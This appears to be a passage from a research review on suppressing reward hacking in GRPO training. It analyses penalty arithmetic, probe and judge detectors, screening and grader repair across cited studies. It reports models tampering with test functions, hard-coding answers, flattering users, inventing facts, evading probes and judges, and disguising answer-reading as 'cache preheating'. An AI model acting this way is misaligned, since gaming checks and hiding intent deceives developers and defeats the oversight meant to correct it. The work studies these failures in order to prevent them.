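
Penalising hacks in the Countdown game also reduced cheating on ordinary programming problems. As the penalty grew, the share of cheats among solutions that passed the visible tests fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems. The model cheated on these problems by hard-coding answers, which it had no occasion to do in Countdown, so penalising one method of cheating also reduced its use of another. It still cheated more on HumanEval than the original model, which had cheated in only 3% of its passing solutions.

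### Prompts that need no detector

Khalifa and colleagues also tried defensive prompts, which forbid tampering and require no flags. The milder of the two told the model to leave test.py alone and fill in the expression by legitimate arithmetic. The stricter one used capital letters and warned that any trick would invalidate the solution. Both suppressed hacking faster than the penalties did but, as already mentioned, greatly lowered true reward.

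It is unclear why the true reward fell. GRPO could do little to reverse the fall, because it learns from differences in reward within a group of rollouts, and there are almost none when nearly every rollout fails.

Inoculation prompting permits hacking during training instead of penalising it. The training prompt tells the model that it can override the test function, and the developer removes that passage afterwards. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked in nearly every training rollout but hardly ever did so after the passage was removed. They had apparently learned to associate hacking with the passage, so restoring it would probably make them hack again.

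Inoculation also lowered true reward, which fell early in training and only partly recovered. A likely reason is that eight successful hacks in a group earn equal rewards, so the model learns nothing about arithmetic from that group. The developer also has to know the loophole in advance, since the prompt must describe it.

### Why a discount can change nothing

The earlier example of a lone hack among seven failures showed that GRPO can cancel a penalty completely. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Take a group of $K$ rollouts in which $k$ are hacks and the rest are ordinary failures, with at least one of each. A pass earns $a$, a failure earns $b$, and every detected hack earns $d$ instead of $a$. The group's mean reward is then

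$$\bar{r} = b + \frac{k}{K}(d - b)$$

Subtracting this mean from each reward gives

$$\text{hack: } \frac{K-k}{K}(d-b), \qquad \text{failure: } -\frac{k}{K}(d-b)$$

With no penalty, the same formulas hold with $a$ in place of $d$. The penalty therefore multiplies every rollout's distance from the mean by the same number:

$$m = \frac{d-b}{a-b}$$

In the Countdown-Code experiments, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so $m = 1 - p$. The standard deviation is multiplied by $m$ too, without its sign. When GRPO divides one by the other, the size of $m$ cancels and only its sign survives. There are three cases:

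- **Discounted reward ($b < d < a$).** $m$ is positive, so every advantage stays exactly as it was, whether the penalty takes away 1% of the difference between a pass and a failure or 99%.
- **Same reward as a failure ($d = b$).** All rewards in the group are equal, so every advantage is zero. The group no longer reinforces the hack, but it does not discourage it either.
- **Lower reward than a failure ($d < b$).** $m$ is negative, so every advantage changes sign. The update now makes the hacks less probable.

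Some versions of GRPO subtract the mean but skip the division. In these versions, the advantages are multiplied by $m$ itself, so a penalty of $p = 0.5$ halves the push toward the hack without reversing it. Setting the reward for a detected hack to $d = 2b - a$ makes $m = -1$, which reverses the push without changing its size, with or without the division. Li and colleagues call this the reflected penalty because $2b - a$ is as far below the failure reward as $a$ is above it. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, a detected hack gets a reward of −1, which corresponds to $p = 2$.

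### Three groups of eight

Most groups in training also contain some correct solutions, which change the result. The next table shows the advantage of a hack in three groups of eight rollouts. Like Li and colleagues, we compute the standard deviation by dividing by $K - 1$ instead of the $K$ used in the earlier examples, which makes the advantages about 6% smaller.

| Group | No penalty (hack earns 1) | $p = 0.5$ (earns 0.5) | $p = 1$ (earns 0) | Reflected (earns −1) |
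|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hacks, 4 failures | +0.94 | +0.94 | 0 | −0.94 |
| 1 correct, 4 hacks, 3 failures | +0.72 | +0.35 | −0.35 | −0.84 |
| 4 correct, 4 hacks | 0 | −0.94 | −0.94 | −0.94 |

In the first group, a penalty of 0.5 has no effect. The mean falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the standard deviation from 0.53 to 0.27, so the hack's advantage stays at 0.94.

One correct solution in the second group weakens the push toward the hacks. The mean is now 0.375, still below the 0.5 that a hack earns. The penalty raises the correct solution's advantage from +0.72 to +1.77, so the group begins to favour the correct solution, but it also still makes the hacks more probable.

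The third group is the only one in which the mild penalty discourages hacking, and there it works exactly as well as the reflected one. Without a penalty, all eight rollouts earn 1, so the model learns nothing from the group. With $p = 0.5$, the mean is 0.75, so the hacks score below the mean and the correct solutions above it.

### When a mild penalty can work

A simple rule covers all of these groups. The mean reward of a group is an average of what the hacks earn, $1 - p$, and what the other rollouts earn. Since a correct solution earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the other rollouts earn on average their success rate, $q$. A hack therefore lies below the group's mean exactly when

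$$1 - p < q$$

The number of hacks in the group does not matter, as long as at least one rollout is honest. A penalty discourages hacking on a task only if the success rate of the model's honest attempts is higher than the value in the last column.

| Penalty $p$ | A detected hack earns | Honest success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | above 75% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | above 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | above 25% |
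| 1 | 0 | above 0% |
| 2 (reflected) | −1 | none |

This rule explains why such mild penalties could succeed in Countdown-Code. When Khalifa and colleagues trained the same model on filtered data, its true reward reached about 0.78, so it could solve most of the puzzles. That reward is above all three thresholds, but only just above the first.

Even with an average of 0.78, the model rarely solves some puzzles, and on those, training with a mild penalty still reinforces the hack. Because the model used almost the same trick on every puzzle, these updates counteract the ones from easy puzzles, which discourage it. At $p = 0.5$, a group with four correct solutions and four hacks would cancel a group with four hacks and four failures. With a larger penalty, more groups discourage the hack, which fits the finding that larger penalties worked better. Confirming this explanation would require hacking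 rates broken down by puzzle difficulty.

The model also had a favourable starting point. It almost never hacked after SFT, so the penalty had to keep hacking rare while the model got better at the game.

Jiang and colleagues tested penalties under much less favourable conditions. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming contest problems with read-only tests and a prompt under which hard-coded answers counted as success. Their learned detector scored each rollout from 0 to 1, and the training program multiplied that score by a weight and subtracted the result from the reward. A weight of 0.5 therefore corresponds roughly to $p = 0.5$. Some training problems had a wrong expected answer in their visible tests, so an honest solution could not pass. The table shows results on new problems with correct tests, averaged over the first 120 steps of training.

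| Weight of the penalty | Cheats among passing solutions | Honest passes among all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

The rule predicts that the smallest penalty should fail here, because a weight of 0.5 requires honest attempts to pass 50% of the time, and they passed only about 27% of the time even when cheating had almost disappeared. At a weight of 1, a detected hack earns about as much as a failure, so only groups with some honest success discourage hacking. This penalty worked slowly, and in six runs that continued to step 360, cheating had fallen to zero over the last 100 steps.

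The simple rule fits the results imperfectly. A second detector, which read the model's activations after asking it whether it had responded truthfully, reduced cheating to 52.5% at the same weight of 0.5. Both detectors gave graded scores instead of a yes or no, so two hacks in one group could receive different penalties, which the rule does not account for.

*From Rebound to Remedy* provides evidence that how much reward models can earn honestly affects hacking, even without a penalty. In its experiments, two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, attempted programming problems and could rewrite the function that tested their code. At first the models often rewrote the tests, but their solutions failed checks they had written themselves. They then went back to writing solutions, earned little reward because the problems were hard, and after about 25 steps returned to cheating, with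 tests that only printed a success message.

When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to cheating. Reducing the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update from 50 to 10 made both models return to cheating sooner. A developer can therefore make a mild penalty more effective by choosing tasks that the model can often solve, though this also removes the hard tasks from which it might learn most.

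### Paying a hack less than a failure

Giving a hack the same reward as a failure can leave a good deal of cheating, although in theory it should be enough whenever the model sometimes succeeds. This happened in the runs by Li and colleagues mentioned earlier. They started from a version of Qwen3-4B that already hacked in 24.2% of its rollouts on LeetCode problems, where a pass earned 3.5 and a failure that compiled earned 0.5. They checked every passing rollout for 40 steps. The table covers the last ten steps of three runs for each penalty.

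| A detected hack earns | Hacks | Attempted hacks, including those with correct answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, like a failure | 21.1%, 1.4%, 8.4% | 43.0%, 1.8%, 15.1% | 40.8%, 39.8%, 32.5% |
| −2.5, reflected | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.1%, 0%, 0% | 43.9%, 39.1%, 35.2% |

Attempts to replace the test function help to explain the difference. An answer that is correct and also replaces the function passes the oracle's check, so it keeps its full reward and GRPO reinforces both behaviours. In the first run with the milder penalty, 16.3% of all answers were of this kind. Groups containing only hacks and failures did nothing to counter this reinforcement, because all their advantages were zero. The reflected penalty also leaves the reward for correct answers unchanged, but it discourages hacks strongly enough that the model stops replacing the function in correct answers too.

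Leftover attempts matter when problems get harder. On new problems in the easiest third, the models trained with the milder penalty tried to replace the test function in 9.6% of their answers, but only 0.2% were hacks, because the answers were nearly always right. In the hardest third, the share of hacks was 4.5%, compared with 0.01% with the reflected penalty.

In the group of four hacks and four failures, the reflected penalty gives each failure an advantage of +0.94, so the update makes wrong answers more probable. The experiments show no sign of harm from this. The share of correct answers was higher with the reflected penalty in two of the three pairs of runs and less than a percentage point lower in the other.

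The size of the penalty seems to matter much less once a hack earns less than a failure. In a single run that checked only some of the groups, Li and colleagues suppressed hacking with a reward of −0.25, slightly below the 0.5 for a failure. Jiang and colleagues gained nothing from a penalty far larger than the reflected one. In runs where all the training problems had correct tests, 2.4% of passing solutions were cheats at a weight of 2, which corresponds to reflection, and 4.7% were at a weight of 10.

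All of this assumes that the detector finds the hacks. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalising detected hacks led models to hack at a high rate in ways the detector missed.

### Advantage Modification

*From Rebound to Remedy* proposes a penalty called Advantage Modification, which needs no examples of hacking to build its detector. Despite the name, it changes the rewards, and GRPO then computes the advantages from them as usual. The method has four steps:

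1. The researchers wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday subjects, in which one sentence expresses the intention to take an illegitimate shortcut and the other does not. They used 60 pairs to build the detector and kept 20 to check it.
2. They averaged the difference between the model's internal activations on the two kinds of sentence. This gives a direction in the activations that stands for taking shortcuts.
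3. During training, a program measures how strongly each rollout's activations point in that direction. It expresses the result as $z$, the number of standard deviations above or below the group's average.
4. Rollouts with a positive $z$ lose part of their reward, and the others keep all of it.

The description of the third step specifies the last token of the prompt. That cannot be right, because all rollouts of a task share the same prompt and would get the same score. The method presumably uses activations from the rollout.

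The experiments compare two ways of lowering a reward $r$, with $\alpha$ setting the strength of the penalty:

$$\text{additive: } r - \alpha z, \qquad \text{multiplicative: } r\,(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z))$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which lies between 0.5 and 1 for positive $z$. The main experiments used $\alpha = 2$. The table gives the hacking rate from tests in which the models could still rewrite the test function, and the share of problems solved from tests in which they could not.

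| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacking | Phi-4-mini: LeetCode solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacking | Llama-3.2-3B: LeetCode solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Blocking the direction while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Additive penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
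| No loophole during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The multiplicative penalty worked best, and it also reduced hacking in Qwen3-4B from 79.0% to 18.1% and in Qwen3-8B from 75.2% to 16.0%. *From Rebound to Remedy* says the multiplicative penalty outperforms the additive one because it concentrates on rollouts with high rewards, but the result about discounted rewards suggests a simpler explanation.

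A successful hack in this environment earns 3.5, and a failure that compiles earns 0.5. If half of a group hacks and the detector separates the two halves cleanly, the hacks have a $z$ of about 1. At $\alpha = 2$, the additive penalty reduces a hack's reward to 1.5, which is still more than the failure earns, while the multiplicative penalty reduces it to −1.6. Any successful hack with a positive $z$ gets a negative reward under the multiplicative penalty at this $\alpha$, because $\sigma(z)$ is above 0.5 when $z$ is positive.

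The results for other strengths support this explanation. At $\alpha = 1$, the multiplicative penalty leaves the same hack with a reward of about 0.9, again more than a failure earns, and Phi-4-mini hacked 84.0% of the time. At $\alpha = 2$, where the hack earns less than a failure, the rate dropped to 24.9%. Stronger penalties reduced it little further.

Comparing each score with the group's average may account for some of the remaining cheating. If all 16 rollouts in a group hack, roughly half score below the average and keep their full reward, so GRPO reinforces those hacks at the expense of the others. Honest rollouts can also lose reward, because some of them must score above average, but this did little damage. When the models trained without the loophole, Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of LeetCode problems and Llama-3.2-3B solved 6.8% with the multiplicative penalty, almost the same as without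 the penalty.

Applying the penalty directly to the advantages would avoid the cancellation, because nothing rescales them afterwards. Li and colleagues show that no advantage in a group of $K$ rollouts can exceed $(K-1)/\sqrt{K}$, which is 2.47 for a group of eight and 3.75 for a group of 16. Subtracting more than that from a detected hack's advantage would make it negative even if every rollout in the group hacks. None of these experiments tested this.

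The comparison also omits the detector that needs the least compute, a program that checks the model's answer for a rewritten test function. Hacks in this environment consist of rewriting that function, so the program would not need to read any activations. A detector built from everyday sentences would be more useful where nobody can write such a program, for instance against hard-coded answers, but the experiments did not include them.

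## Detectors that make mistakes and models that learn to exploit them

A diff of the protected files cannot detect flattery or invented facts, because neither changes those files. To catch them, the developer needs another detector, such as a language-model judge that reads the answer or a probe of the model's activations. Both cost far less than expert review, but both make mistakes, and reinforcement learning favours the hacks they miss.

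Judges can cost more than probes. Manifund's *Mitigating reward hacking through RL training interventions*, a funding page for the 2025 benchmark by Wong, Engels and Nanda, lists $884 for calls to the judge. Six runs used the judge, each with 51,200 rollouts, so it cost at most about 0.3 cents per rollout, roughly seven times the earlier estimate for the probe.

### The inequality a penalty must satisfy

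Suppose a pass earns 1 and a flag subtracts $p$. The detector flags a share $d$ of hacks (the detection rate) and a share $e$ of honest attempts (the false-positive rate). Honest attempts succeed at rate $q$. The average rewards are then

$$\text{hack: } 1 - dp, \qquad \text{honest attempt: } q - ep$$

and honest work pays better when

$$(d - e)\,p > 1 - q$$

The left-hand side is the extra penalty for hacking, and the right-hand side is the reward the model gives up by working honestly. With a perfect detector, $d = 1$ and $e = 0$, which gives the earlier rule $1 - p < q$.

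*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) gives figures for a programming environment. Code earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3.0 for passing the tests, and it loses 3.0 if the detector flags it, so $p = 1$. The paper's example uses a detector that is right 90% of the time and an honest success rate of 35%, which was the average when hacking began.

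$$\text{hack: } 0.5 + 3.0 - 0.9 \times 3.0 = 0.8$$

$$\text{honest attempt: } 0.5 + 0.35 \times 3.0 - 0.1 \times 3.0 = 1.25$$

Honest work therefore earns more reward. The paper says the false flags fall on 10% of correct attempts, but that would give about 1.45. Getting 1.25 requires false flags on 10% of all honest attempts, including failed ones.

The advantage depends on how good the model is at the task. At the start of training it solved about 20% of the problems, and at that rate hacking and honest work both yield a reward of 0.8.

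The next table applies the inequality at $p = 1$ to two simulated detectors with random errors and to the study's real detectors. The real detectors' error rates come from tests on programming answers before training.

| Detector | Hacks detected | Honest answers flagged | $d - e$ | Honest success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | above 20% |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 0.40 | above 60% |
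| Judge: Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 4.7% | 0.82 | above 18% |
| Judge: DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84% | 11.1% | 0.73 | above 27% |
| Judge: Qwen3 235B | 67% | 3.5% | 0.64 | above 36% |
| Judge: GLM 5.1 | 67% | 4.2% | 0.63 | above 37% |
| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 0.41 | above 59% |
| Probe, low threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 0.48 | above 52% |
| Probe, strict threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 0.12 | above 88% |

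At a success rate of 35%, hacking earns more reward on average than not hacking under the probe at all three thresholds, even if the model never learns to evade it. Doubling the penalty would lower the required success rate at the standard threshold from 59% to 17%, but it would also penalize every false flag twice as heavily.

The inequality compares averages, so it can understate the penalty needed on the hardest problems. On a problem that the model never solves, $q$ is 0, so even the 90% detector needs a penalty above 1.25, or 3.75 points in this environment. In one run of the 2025 benchmark with such a detector and a penalty of 3 points, hacking became the dominant behavior. The researchers suggested raising the penalty to 4 points.

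Statisticians call the difference $d - e$ Youden's index. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive how it affects training when a grader makes random errors. If the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, the model improves, and the errors mainly slow it down. If the two rates are equal, the model learns nothing, and if the grader accepts wrong answers more often, the model gets worse. Their analysis includes only good and bad answers, which corresponds to $q = 1$ here, where any detector with $d > e$ is enough. Penalising hacks requires more than $d > e$ because honest attempts often fail.

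### Three environments for one small model

Wong and colleagues tested detectors on Qwen3-4B in three environments, with ten runs per setting. Each run used a different random seed, which also changed the order of the training data. The model learned every hack during reinforcement learning, without prompts or example solutions that encouraged hacking.

| Environment | Task | Flaw in the reward | Hack |
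|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Solve LeetCode problems | An answer can replace the test function | Tampering with the test |
| Medical chat | Match a physician's answer to a patient | Half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion | Sycophancy |
| Biography | Write a paragraph about a famous person | Detail counts double | Invented facts |

Only the programming hack involves tampering. In the biography environment, the unmonitored model's score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of its claims supported by a reference text fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

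The model wrote no visible reasoning, so the detectors used only its answers and activations. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising a model's visible reasoning can teach it to hide its intent.

In the programming environment, a run counted as hacked if hacks outnumbered correct answers or the share of correct answers fell below half its original level. The researchers first tried a penalty as large as the reward for a pass. Their standard judge was Qwen3 235B, and their standard probe was trained on general examples of deception. Most runs still counted as hacked. With the judge, the trained models solved slightly more problems than the original model but far fewer than models trained without the loophole. With the probe, they solved slightly fewer than the original model.

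### Random errors and errors a model can exploit

Wong and colleagues then simulated less accurate detectors by flipping some of the perfect labels at random. The simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved learning at least as well as the real detectors, including some that had been more accurate before training.

Accuracy is a crude way to compare these detectors. The Qwen3 judge was 86% accurate overall but caught only 67% of hacks, so it should do worse than the 90% simulation under the inequality alone. The 70% simulation is more informative. Its $d - e$ of 0.40 is close to the probe's and well below the judge's 0.64, yet it did at least as well as both, probably because random errors have no pattern for the model to learn.

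In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied the same difference in graders by training two models on sums of decimal numbers and controlling which mistakes the grader made. Random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final result. A grader that accepted near misses was much more harmful. Within about 50 steps it was accepting almost every wrong answer, and learning stalled.

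In a further test, the grader accepted near misses only on one side of the correct answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, so it made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo3-7B. A developer who chose between the two graders by their initial error rates would therefore have picked the more harmful one. The one-sided errors probably taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

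Egashira and colleagues relate the damage to how often a rewarded pattern appears at first and to its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of answers containing the pattern, measured under the true reward. A pattern that tends to accompany correct answers spreads, and progress stalls below the usual level. A pattern that tends to accompany wrong answers can destroy the skill altogether if it is common at first, but usually dies out if it is rare.

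Lie detectors carry the same risk. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) gave an undetected lie a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a fraction $d$ of lies, the average reward for lying is $2 - 3d$, so the model should learn to be honest when $d$ is more than a third. This assumes that the detection rate stays the same during training, but GRPO sometimes produced models that evaded the detector and lied in more than 85% of their answers. GRPO produced honest models when the detection rate was high enough, or when a strong enough penalty kept the model close to an earlier copy of itself.

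### Accuracy before and during training

GLM 5.1 and the Qwen3 judge had almost the same error rates before training, but after training, the models penalised by GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those penalised by Qwen3. Wong and colleagues found that more capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training and allowed less hacking, but they tested only four judges. Letting the judge reason first helped Qwen3 but made GLM 5.1 worse.

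Replacing a judge after the model has learned to fool it may not help much. In three runs, the accuracy of the Qwen3 judge fell by 43%, and the accuracy of the other three judges, which had played no part in that training, fell by 30 to 34%. Different judges can be fooled in the same ways, so combining them may also be less useful than it sounds. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that they were worth about two independent votes.

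Probes lost accuracy in two ways. Hacks they had missed from the start became common, and later the model's activations changed so that the probes gave lower scores to the same kinds of answers. The researchers measured the second effect by comparing a probe's scores on the trained model's activations with its scores on the original model's. Most of the change occurred at or near the layer the probe read.

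*From Rebound to Remedy* reports that its direction for taking shortcuts barely changed during reinforcement learning, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The models compared were trained without a penalty on that direction, so the result does not show whether the direction would stay the same if training penalized it.

A detector can deteriorate even when no hacking occurs. In one run with a low threshold, the probe at first flagged about 60% of the answers, though none were hacks. The model gradually changed until the probe flagged almost none. The answers looked normal, but the probe's detection rate on a stored set of hacks had fallen from 89% to 48%. If the model had discovered the loophole later, the probe would have missed about half of its hacks.

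### How strongly to apply the signal

Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the detector's threshold, and whether the penalty was fixed or grew with the detector's score. They also tried screening, which leaves flagged rollouts out of the update.

Weak penalties did not stop hacking, and the model did not need to evade the detector. The inequality predicts this. If the penalty is half the reward for a pass, honest attempts earn more than hacking only when they succeed more than 50% of the time, even with a perfect detector. Penalties that made up a larger share of the total reward suppressed hacking better, but they also changed the activations more. When the penalty grew with the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs ended with the model giving worthless answers that the probe did not flag. Almost every genuine attempt lost some reward, so avoiding the probe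 earned more than solving problems.

Screening with a probe did not measurably shift the activations, although hacks that the probe missed could still spread. Screening with a judge was no better than a penalty.

### Why screening with perfect labels failed

When screening used perfect labels and left every hack out of the update, hacking still emerged in four of ten runs.

An answer counted as a hack only if it replaced the test function, passed its own test and failed the real one. Correct answers that replaced the function stayed in the data and earned the full reward. Failed attempts to tamper also stayed in the data but earned little. In a run that the paper examines in detail, these answers came to make up most of the unscreened data. The model was learning to replace the test function, which produced hacks on problems it could not solve.

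Screening can even make tampering appear to improve correctness. Suppose four of eight rollouts replace the test function and four do not, and one answer in each set of four is correct, so tampering makes no difference to correctness. Screening with the correctness label removes the three wrong rollouts that tampered but keeps the three wrong ones that did not. Among the five rollouts left, the only one that tampered is correct, while three of the four that did not are wrong. Tampering now has what Egashira and colleagues call a positive conditional advantage, so GRPO reinforces it.

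The next table shows the total advantage of the four rollouts that tampered, as a rough measure of how strongly the update encourages tampering. A rollout gets a reward of 0 if it fails or is penalised, and 1 otherwise.

| Treatment | Total advantage of the tampering rollouts |
|---|---|
| None | +3.10 |
| Screen by correctness label | +1.22 |
| Penalise by correctness label | 0 |
| Screen by tamper flag | 0 |
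| Penalise by tamper flag | −1.51 |

In this example, penalising by the correctness label leaves tampering neutral, because the reward for the one correct answer offsets the penalties for the three hacks. A tamper flag treats all four rollouts alike, so screening by the flag removes the reward for tampering, and penalising by it discourages tampering.

In this environment, a tamper flag therefore targets the behaviour better than a correctness label does. It also takes fewer resources, because a program can set it without running the real tests. The flag sacrifices some correct answers, but few at the start, because the untrained model almost never defined that function.

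Wong and colleagues did not run this comparison, so the flag's advantage is an inference from their explanation and the arithmetic above. They similarly recommended a sensitive detector for screening, one that would also remove many attempted hacks. A tamper flag does not help in the medical and biography environments, where the model hacks without touching the grader.

### Easier problems and the other environments

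Easier training problems reduced hacking with and without a detector. The model initially solved 20% of the standard problems, and it hacked in all ten unmonitored runs on them. On a set where it initially solved 49%, it hacked in six, and hacking started about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the runs on easy problems to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems had not merely postponed the hacking.

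Without a penalty, hacking always earns at least as much reward as honest work, so the inequality cannot explain why four unmonitored runs did not learn to hack. The size of the advantages may explain it. In a large group where 20% of rollouts pass, a rare hack gets an advantage of about +2.0. Where half pass, it gets about +1.0, and training also reinforces many correct solutions. The model may then become good at the task before the hack spreads.

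For the medical and biography environments, the researchers combined easier problems with more sensitive detectors, used a more capable judge, and replaced the probe's penalty with screening.

In the medical environment, these changes reduced sycophancy to the level of models trained without the loophole, whether the detector was the judge or the probe. Performance fell by 1.2% with the probe and did not fall with the judge. In a test before training, the improved probe caught 75% of hacks but also flagged 48% of honest answers. Screening made these false alarms tolerable because it discards flagged answers without penalising them, though the model then learns from fewer examples.

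The biography results depended much more on the detector. The improved judge cut hacking by 86.2 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, while the improved probe cut it by only about 9 points. The probe caught 68% of hacks in earlier tests but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. Easier problems and screening slightly worsened the probe's results, so the recommendations do not apply to every task.

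### What changed since the 2025 benchmark

The earlier benchmark by the same three researchers was much more encouraging about probes. The table compares the programming experiments.

| | 2025 benchmark | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per setting | 3 | 10 |
| Training steps | 200 | 400 |
| Examples used to train the standard probe | Hacks from the same kind of environment | Deception in unrelated settings |
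| Runs with a probe penalty | None hacked | Most hacked |
| Screening with perfect labels | 0.9% hacking | Hacking broke out in 4 of 10 runs |

The probe's training data probably explains much of the difference. In 2026 the researchers also built a probe from the outputs of three earlier runs in which the model hacked. When they repeated those three runs with the probe in place, the model never hacked and its activations did not shift. In seven runs with new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations shifted about as much as they had with the standard probe. A similar shift could have gone unnoticed in the 2025 runs, since the model hacked in few of them.

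To build a probe like this, the developer must first let several runs hack and then label their answers with a correctness oracle. In the programming environment, this took roughly 10,000 labelled answers, compared with 102,400 rollouts in one 400-step run. The developer can avoid repeating this work only if the probe keeps working on later runs, which is uncertain because the activations shift.

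The longer runs and additional seeds also revealed rare failures. In 2025, hacking had already risen slowly under screening with perfect labels, but three short runs were too few to show how often it would become widespread.

The researchers' conclusions changed accordingly. The conference version of the earlier work, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, reports that the best methods matched the performance of training without a loophole and did not significantly increase hacking. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues found no method that fully prevented hacking without reducing performance, and they warn that better detectors cannot replace careful environment design.

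## Screening rollouts, removing tasks or repairing the grader instead

Instead of penalizing a flagged rollout, the developer can leave it out of the update, remove the whole task from training, or repair the grader so that the same trick stops working. A fair comparison of these responses needs the same detector in every run, since a better detector would improve any of them. Lu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent made such a comparison in their study of 256 software repositories, which supplied the earlier example of a full penalty.

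### The same detector in every run

Each repository contains a Python programming task and a flawed grader. There are eight families of 32 repositories, and each family has a different flaw. In one family the model can edit the tests, in another it can read the expected answers from a stored file, and in a third the submitted code can override the comparison that decides whether an answer is right. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B on 8,000 honest examples and 3,000 hacks. They then ran GRPO for 160 steps, with 16 tasks per step and 16 rollouts per task.

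Every run in the next table except the one with no remedy used the execution-based detector described earlier, which checks for tampering and reruns the code in a clean workspace.

| Response to a flag | Hacks over the whole run | Hacks in the last ten steps | New tasks solved (Pass@8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 66.1% | 21.7% |
| Penalty: reward set to 0 | 0.14% | 0.00% | 38.3% |
| Screening | 0.23% | 0.12% | 40.0% |
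| Removal of the task | 44.6% | 68.7% | 21.7% |
| Repair of that grader only | 0.30% | 0.00% | 44.2% |
| Repair, copied to similar repositories | 0.06% | 0.04% | 46.7% |

Pass@8 is the share of 120 new tasks that the model solved correctly in at least one of eight attempts. It was 24.2% before reinforcement learning, so training with no remedy or with task removal did not improve the model.

Penalties, screening and repair all kept hacking far below 1%. The trained models also hardly ever hacked on the new tasks, even though the graders for those tasks were still flawed. The methods differed in how much the models learned. Out of 120 new tasks, the model solved 46 after penalties, 48 after screening and 56 after repair with copying.

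### What false flags do to a penalty

The clean rerun stops after 8 seconds, but the training grader allows 30 seconds for a full test suite. A correct but slow solution can therefore pass the tests, time out in the rerun and lose its reward. Lu and colleagues report that the penalty zeroed the rewards of more than ten times as many valid solutions as hacks, and they blame these errors for the lower score on new tasks.

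A longer time limit for the rerun might have removed many of the false flags, so the penalty could work better than it appears to here. Another run, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, also casts doubt on the explanation. The judge read the code without comments or reasoning and wrongly flagged 5.6% of valid solutions, about 86 for every hack it caught, yet the trained model still solved 47 of the new tasks, one more than with the execution-based detector.

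When the judge could also read the model's reasoning, hacks made up 39.6% of rollouts. After step 67, the judge caught fewer than 1% of these hacks because the model described reading stored answers as routine work, such as "cache preheating".

### Why removing tasks failed

In the removal run, a single flag permanently removed a repository from the pool. By step 55, the pool had shrunk from 256 repositories to 5.

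False flags add up quickly under such a rule. If the detector wrongly flags a share $\alpha$ of correct solutions, and a group contains $n$ of them, the chance of losing the task on one visit is

$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^n$$

With $\alpha$ at 1.5%, roughly the rate in the repair runs, a task that the model solves in all 16 rollouts has a 21% chance of removal each time it comes up. Other tasks were removed because the model really did hack them, starting with the hard ones, where early hacking grew 2.4 times as fast as on easy ones. Hacking became widespread at step 57, compared with step 72 when there was no remedy. The repositories still in the pool had never triggered a flag, so the detector presumably missed these hacks.

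Removal makes more sense when the task is broken. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports that in 2.5% of cases the grader applied the reference patch itself, so the reward did not depend on the agent's work. The developers removed those tasks.

Liu and colleagues also removed tasks before training, keeping 7,500 of the 17,861 that had passed the standard check. They saved 1,233 of these by rewriting the bug reports to state what the tests required. When wrong patches passed a task's tests, they tried strengthening the tests instead of discarding the task. In matched runs, the stricter tests improved performance on new tasks but lowered scores on the training tasks, as one would expect.

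### What screening leaves out

When a detector wrongly flags a correct solution, screening does less harm than a penalty because it ignores the solution instead of making it less likely. But if the group has no other correct solution, the model learns nothing from that group under either method.

Lu and colleagues found that 18.2% of groups in the screening run gave no learning signal, and they attribute this to hacks crowding out honest solutions on hard tasks. But successful hacks were too rare to explain most of these groups. They made up 0.23% of the 40,960 rollouts, or about 94, so they could have affected at most about 94 of the 2,560 groups (3.7%). In most of the other groups that gave no signal, probably either every rollout failed honestly or the flags removed the only correct answers.

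Screening can also give the model a way to avoid bad rewards. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a case at Cursor, which makes a programming assistant. Engineers there discarded every training example in which the model issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. The engineers fixed this by treating those examples as failures.

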